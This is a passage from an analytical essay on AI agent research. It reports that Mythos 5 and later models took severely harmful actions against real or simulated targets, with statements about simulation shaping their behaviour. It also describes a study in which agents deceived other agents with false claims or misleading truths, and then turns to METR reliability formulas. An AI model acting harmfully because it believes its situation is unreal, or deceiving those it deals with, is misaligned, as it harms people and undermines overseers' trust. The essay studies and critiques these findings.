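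Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

### When a label passes for a finding

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents, in July, was simpler. It said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' reasoning, where they had repeatedly written that the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5's answers depended partly on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of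 its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the exchange as private.

Evidence from inside the model was no more conclusive. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 points in its reasoning during the run. At 44 of those points, a tool that turns the model's internal activity into sentences produced some version of "this is real". The tool's output is sometimes made up, so Anthropic gives the result little weight.

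Some critics think the whole field moves too easily from behaviour to states of mind. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming AI with the search for language in apes. Vansh Gupta and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that such research "needs stronger evidence". In *Trilemma* (2026), Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi summarise the objection. Researchers observe a behaviour, give it a name from everyday psychology, such as "deception", and then treat the name as proof of the state of mind that normally goes with it.

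Taraz and colleagues describe their AI agents as deceiving one another. In their experiment, four employees of an imaginary company each have an agent, and the agents settle who will do which task. In private messages, two of the employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with a third, Bob, because he has harassed them. One of the two has to work with him, and the agents are instructed not to reveal anything their employee has said in private. Across seven models with publicly available weights, 135 of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol tried to get the task without Bob, although they weren't instructed to. Of those, 107 defended the choice with false claims or with true statements that hid the real reason.

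They defend the vocabulary on the grounds that it helps with prediction. They say an observer who has inferred from the first half of a run what an agent is trying to achieve can forecast the second half "far better than without this hypothesis". They cite Dennett and make no claim about what such words would mean if applied to a person's mind. They also define deception by behaviour, as systematically trying to cause a false belief, so that the label doesn't assume an intention.

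This is the right kind of answer to the critics, because a label that improves forecasts does more than describe what has already happened. But Taraz and colleagues don't report how much better the forecasts are. Researchers could test this directly by showing several forecasters the first half of each run, giving some a description of the agent's goal and others a list of its habits, and scoring their predictions of the second half. Orseau and colleagues made a similar comparison between agents and devices, but only for a triangle on a small grid.

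One experiment by Taraz and colleagues tests a goal against a simple alternative explanation. Alice wants to avoid Bob. A colleague called George asks her to do something at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes a meeting at the same time, the only time he is free. Alice's agent can accept George's request and tell Bob that she is busy. It might do this to keep her away from Bob, or because it treats any appointment as fixed. The researchers also ran the scene without Alice's wish to avoid Bob, and her agent then usually asked George to reschedule. With the wish included, GPT-5.6 Sol used George's request as an excuse in eight of ten runs. The goal explanation predicts this difference for that model, but a habit of treating appointments as fixed would have produced the same behaviour in both versions.

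The goal was much less useful for predicting which means an agent would choose. Someone who knew only that each agent wanted to keep Alice away from Bob would have expected them all to behave alike. In the main experiment, 11 of the 20 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol said nothing deceptive, while every agent running on Kimi K3 misled the others. Yet Kimi K3 rarely used the ready-made excuse in the excuse experiment, where stricter privacy instructions may account for part of the contrast.

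The defence also works better for some mental words than for others. Saying that an agent "is trying to avoid Bob" helps predict many of its later actions, but saying that it "knows that this claim is false" is harder to support. Twenty agents noted in their reasoning that a claim was false before they made it, but 18 of them then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Taraz and colleagues accept that it is often difficult to establish whether an agent holds a given belief at a given moment. Evidence that a goal ascription predicts well therefore does not justify every other mental word used in the same sentence.

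### When an agent will fail

An employer who knows that an agent wants to finish a job still doesn't know whether it will. People usually estimate this from the agent's record on similar jobs. The evaluator METR summarises such records as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

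Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert such a figure into other levels of reliability. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time. If T is its time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t / T)

and the longest task it can complete with probability p is

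T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The maze with ten forks worked the same way, with the same chance of a fatal wrong turn at each fork. For a horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives task lengths of about 8.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability and 23 minutes at 99 per cent. An employer who could accept only one failure in a hundred would have to limit the agent to jobs of about 23 minutes or less, although its goal would be the same in longer jobs.

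If agents fail at a constant rate, Ord suggests that this is because long tasks consist of many smaller ones, failing any of these ruins the whole, and agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes. Saying that an agent has a goal predicts that it will look for another way when one step fails, so poor recovery would limit how often that prediction comes true. People seemed to do better in the same data. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20 per cent of those that took 12 hours, compared with the 6 per cent or so expected at a constant rate of failure. Ord points out that this could be because people recover better, or only because the figures mix people of different ability.

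In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had shown that every model's rate of failure falls as a task continues. The revised formula is

0.5^((t / T)^k)

where k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and a value of 1 would restore the constant rate. With k at 0.6, an agent ten hours into a task is only about 40 per cent as likely to fail in the next minute as it was after one hour. It needn't have become more careful. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail early on the hard ones, and the runs that last longest are mostly on the easier ones.

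The revision makes agents look better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Under it, a 27-hour horizon implies a horizon of about 4 hours at 80 per cent success and under 90 seconds at 99 per cent. METR's measured values for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, fall between the two formulas' predictions. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) quotes those for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong.

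| Model | Measured at 50% | Measured at 80% | At 80% with a constant rate | At 80% with a falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |

The constant-rate formula was too optimistic for both models, and more so for the newer one. Neither formula gives a reliable 99 per cent horizon. Ord notes that another curve fits the data about as well as his revised one but gives a horizon 20 times as long, and he concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

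Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model's success rate should therefore be much the same across that range, so a very small change in reliability could move its 99 per cent horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Even the 50 per cent figures are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

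Reliability can also vary greatly between workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on research work inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The agents were presumably trying to do what someone had asked in both settings, so a difference in their goals is unlikely to explain the gap.
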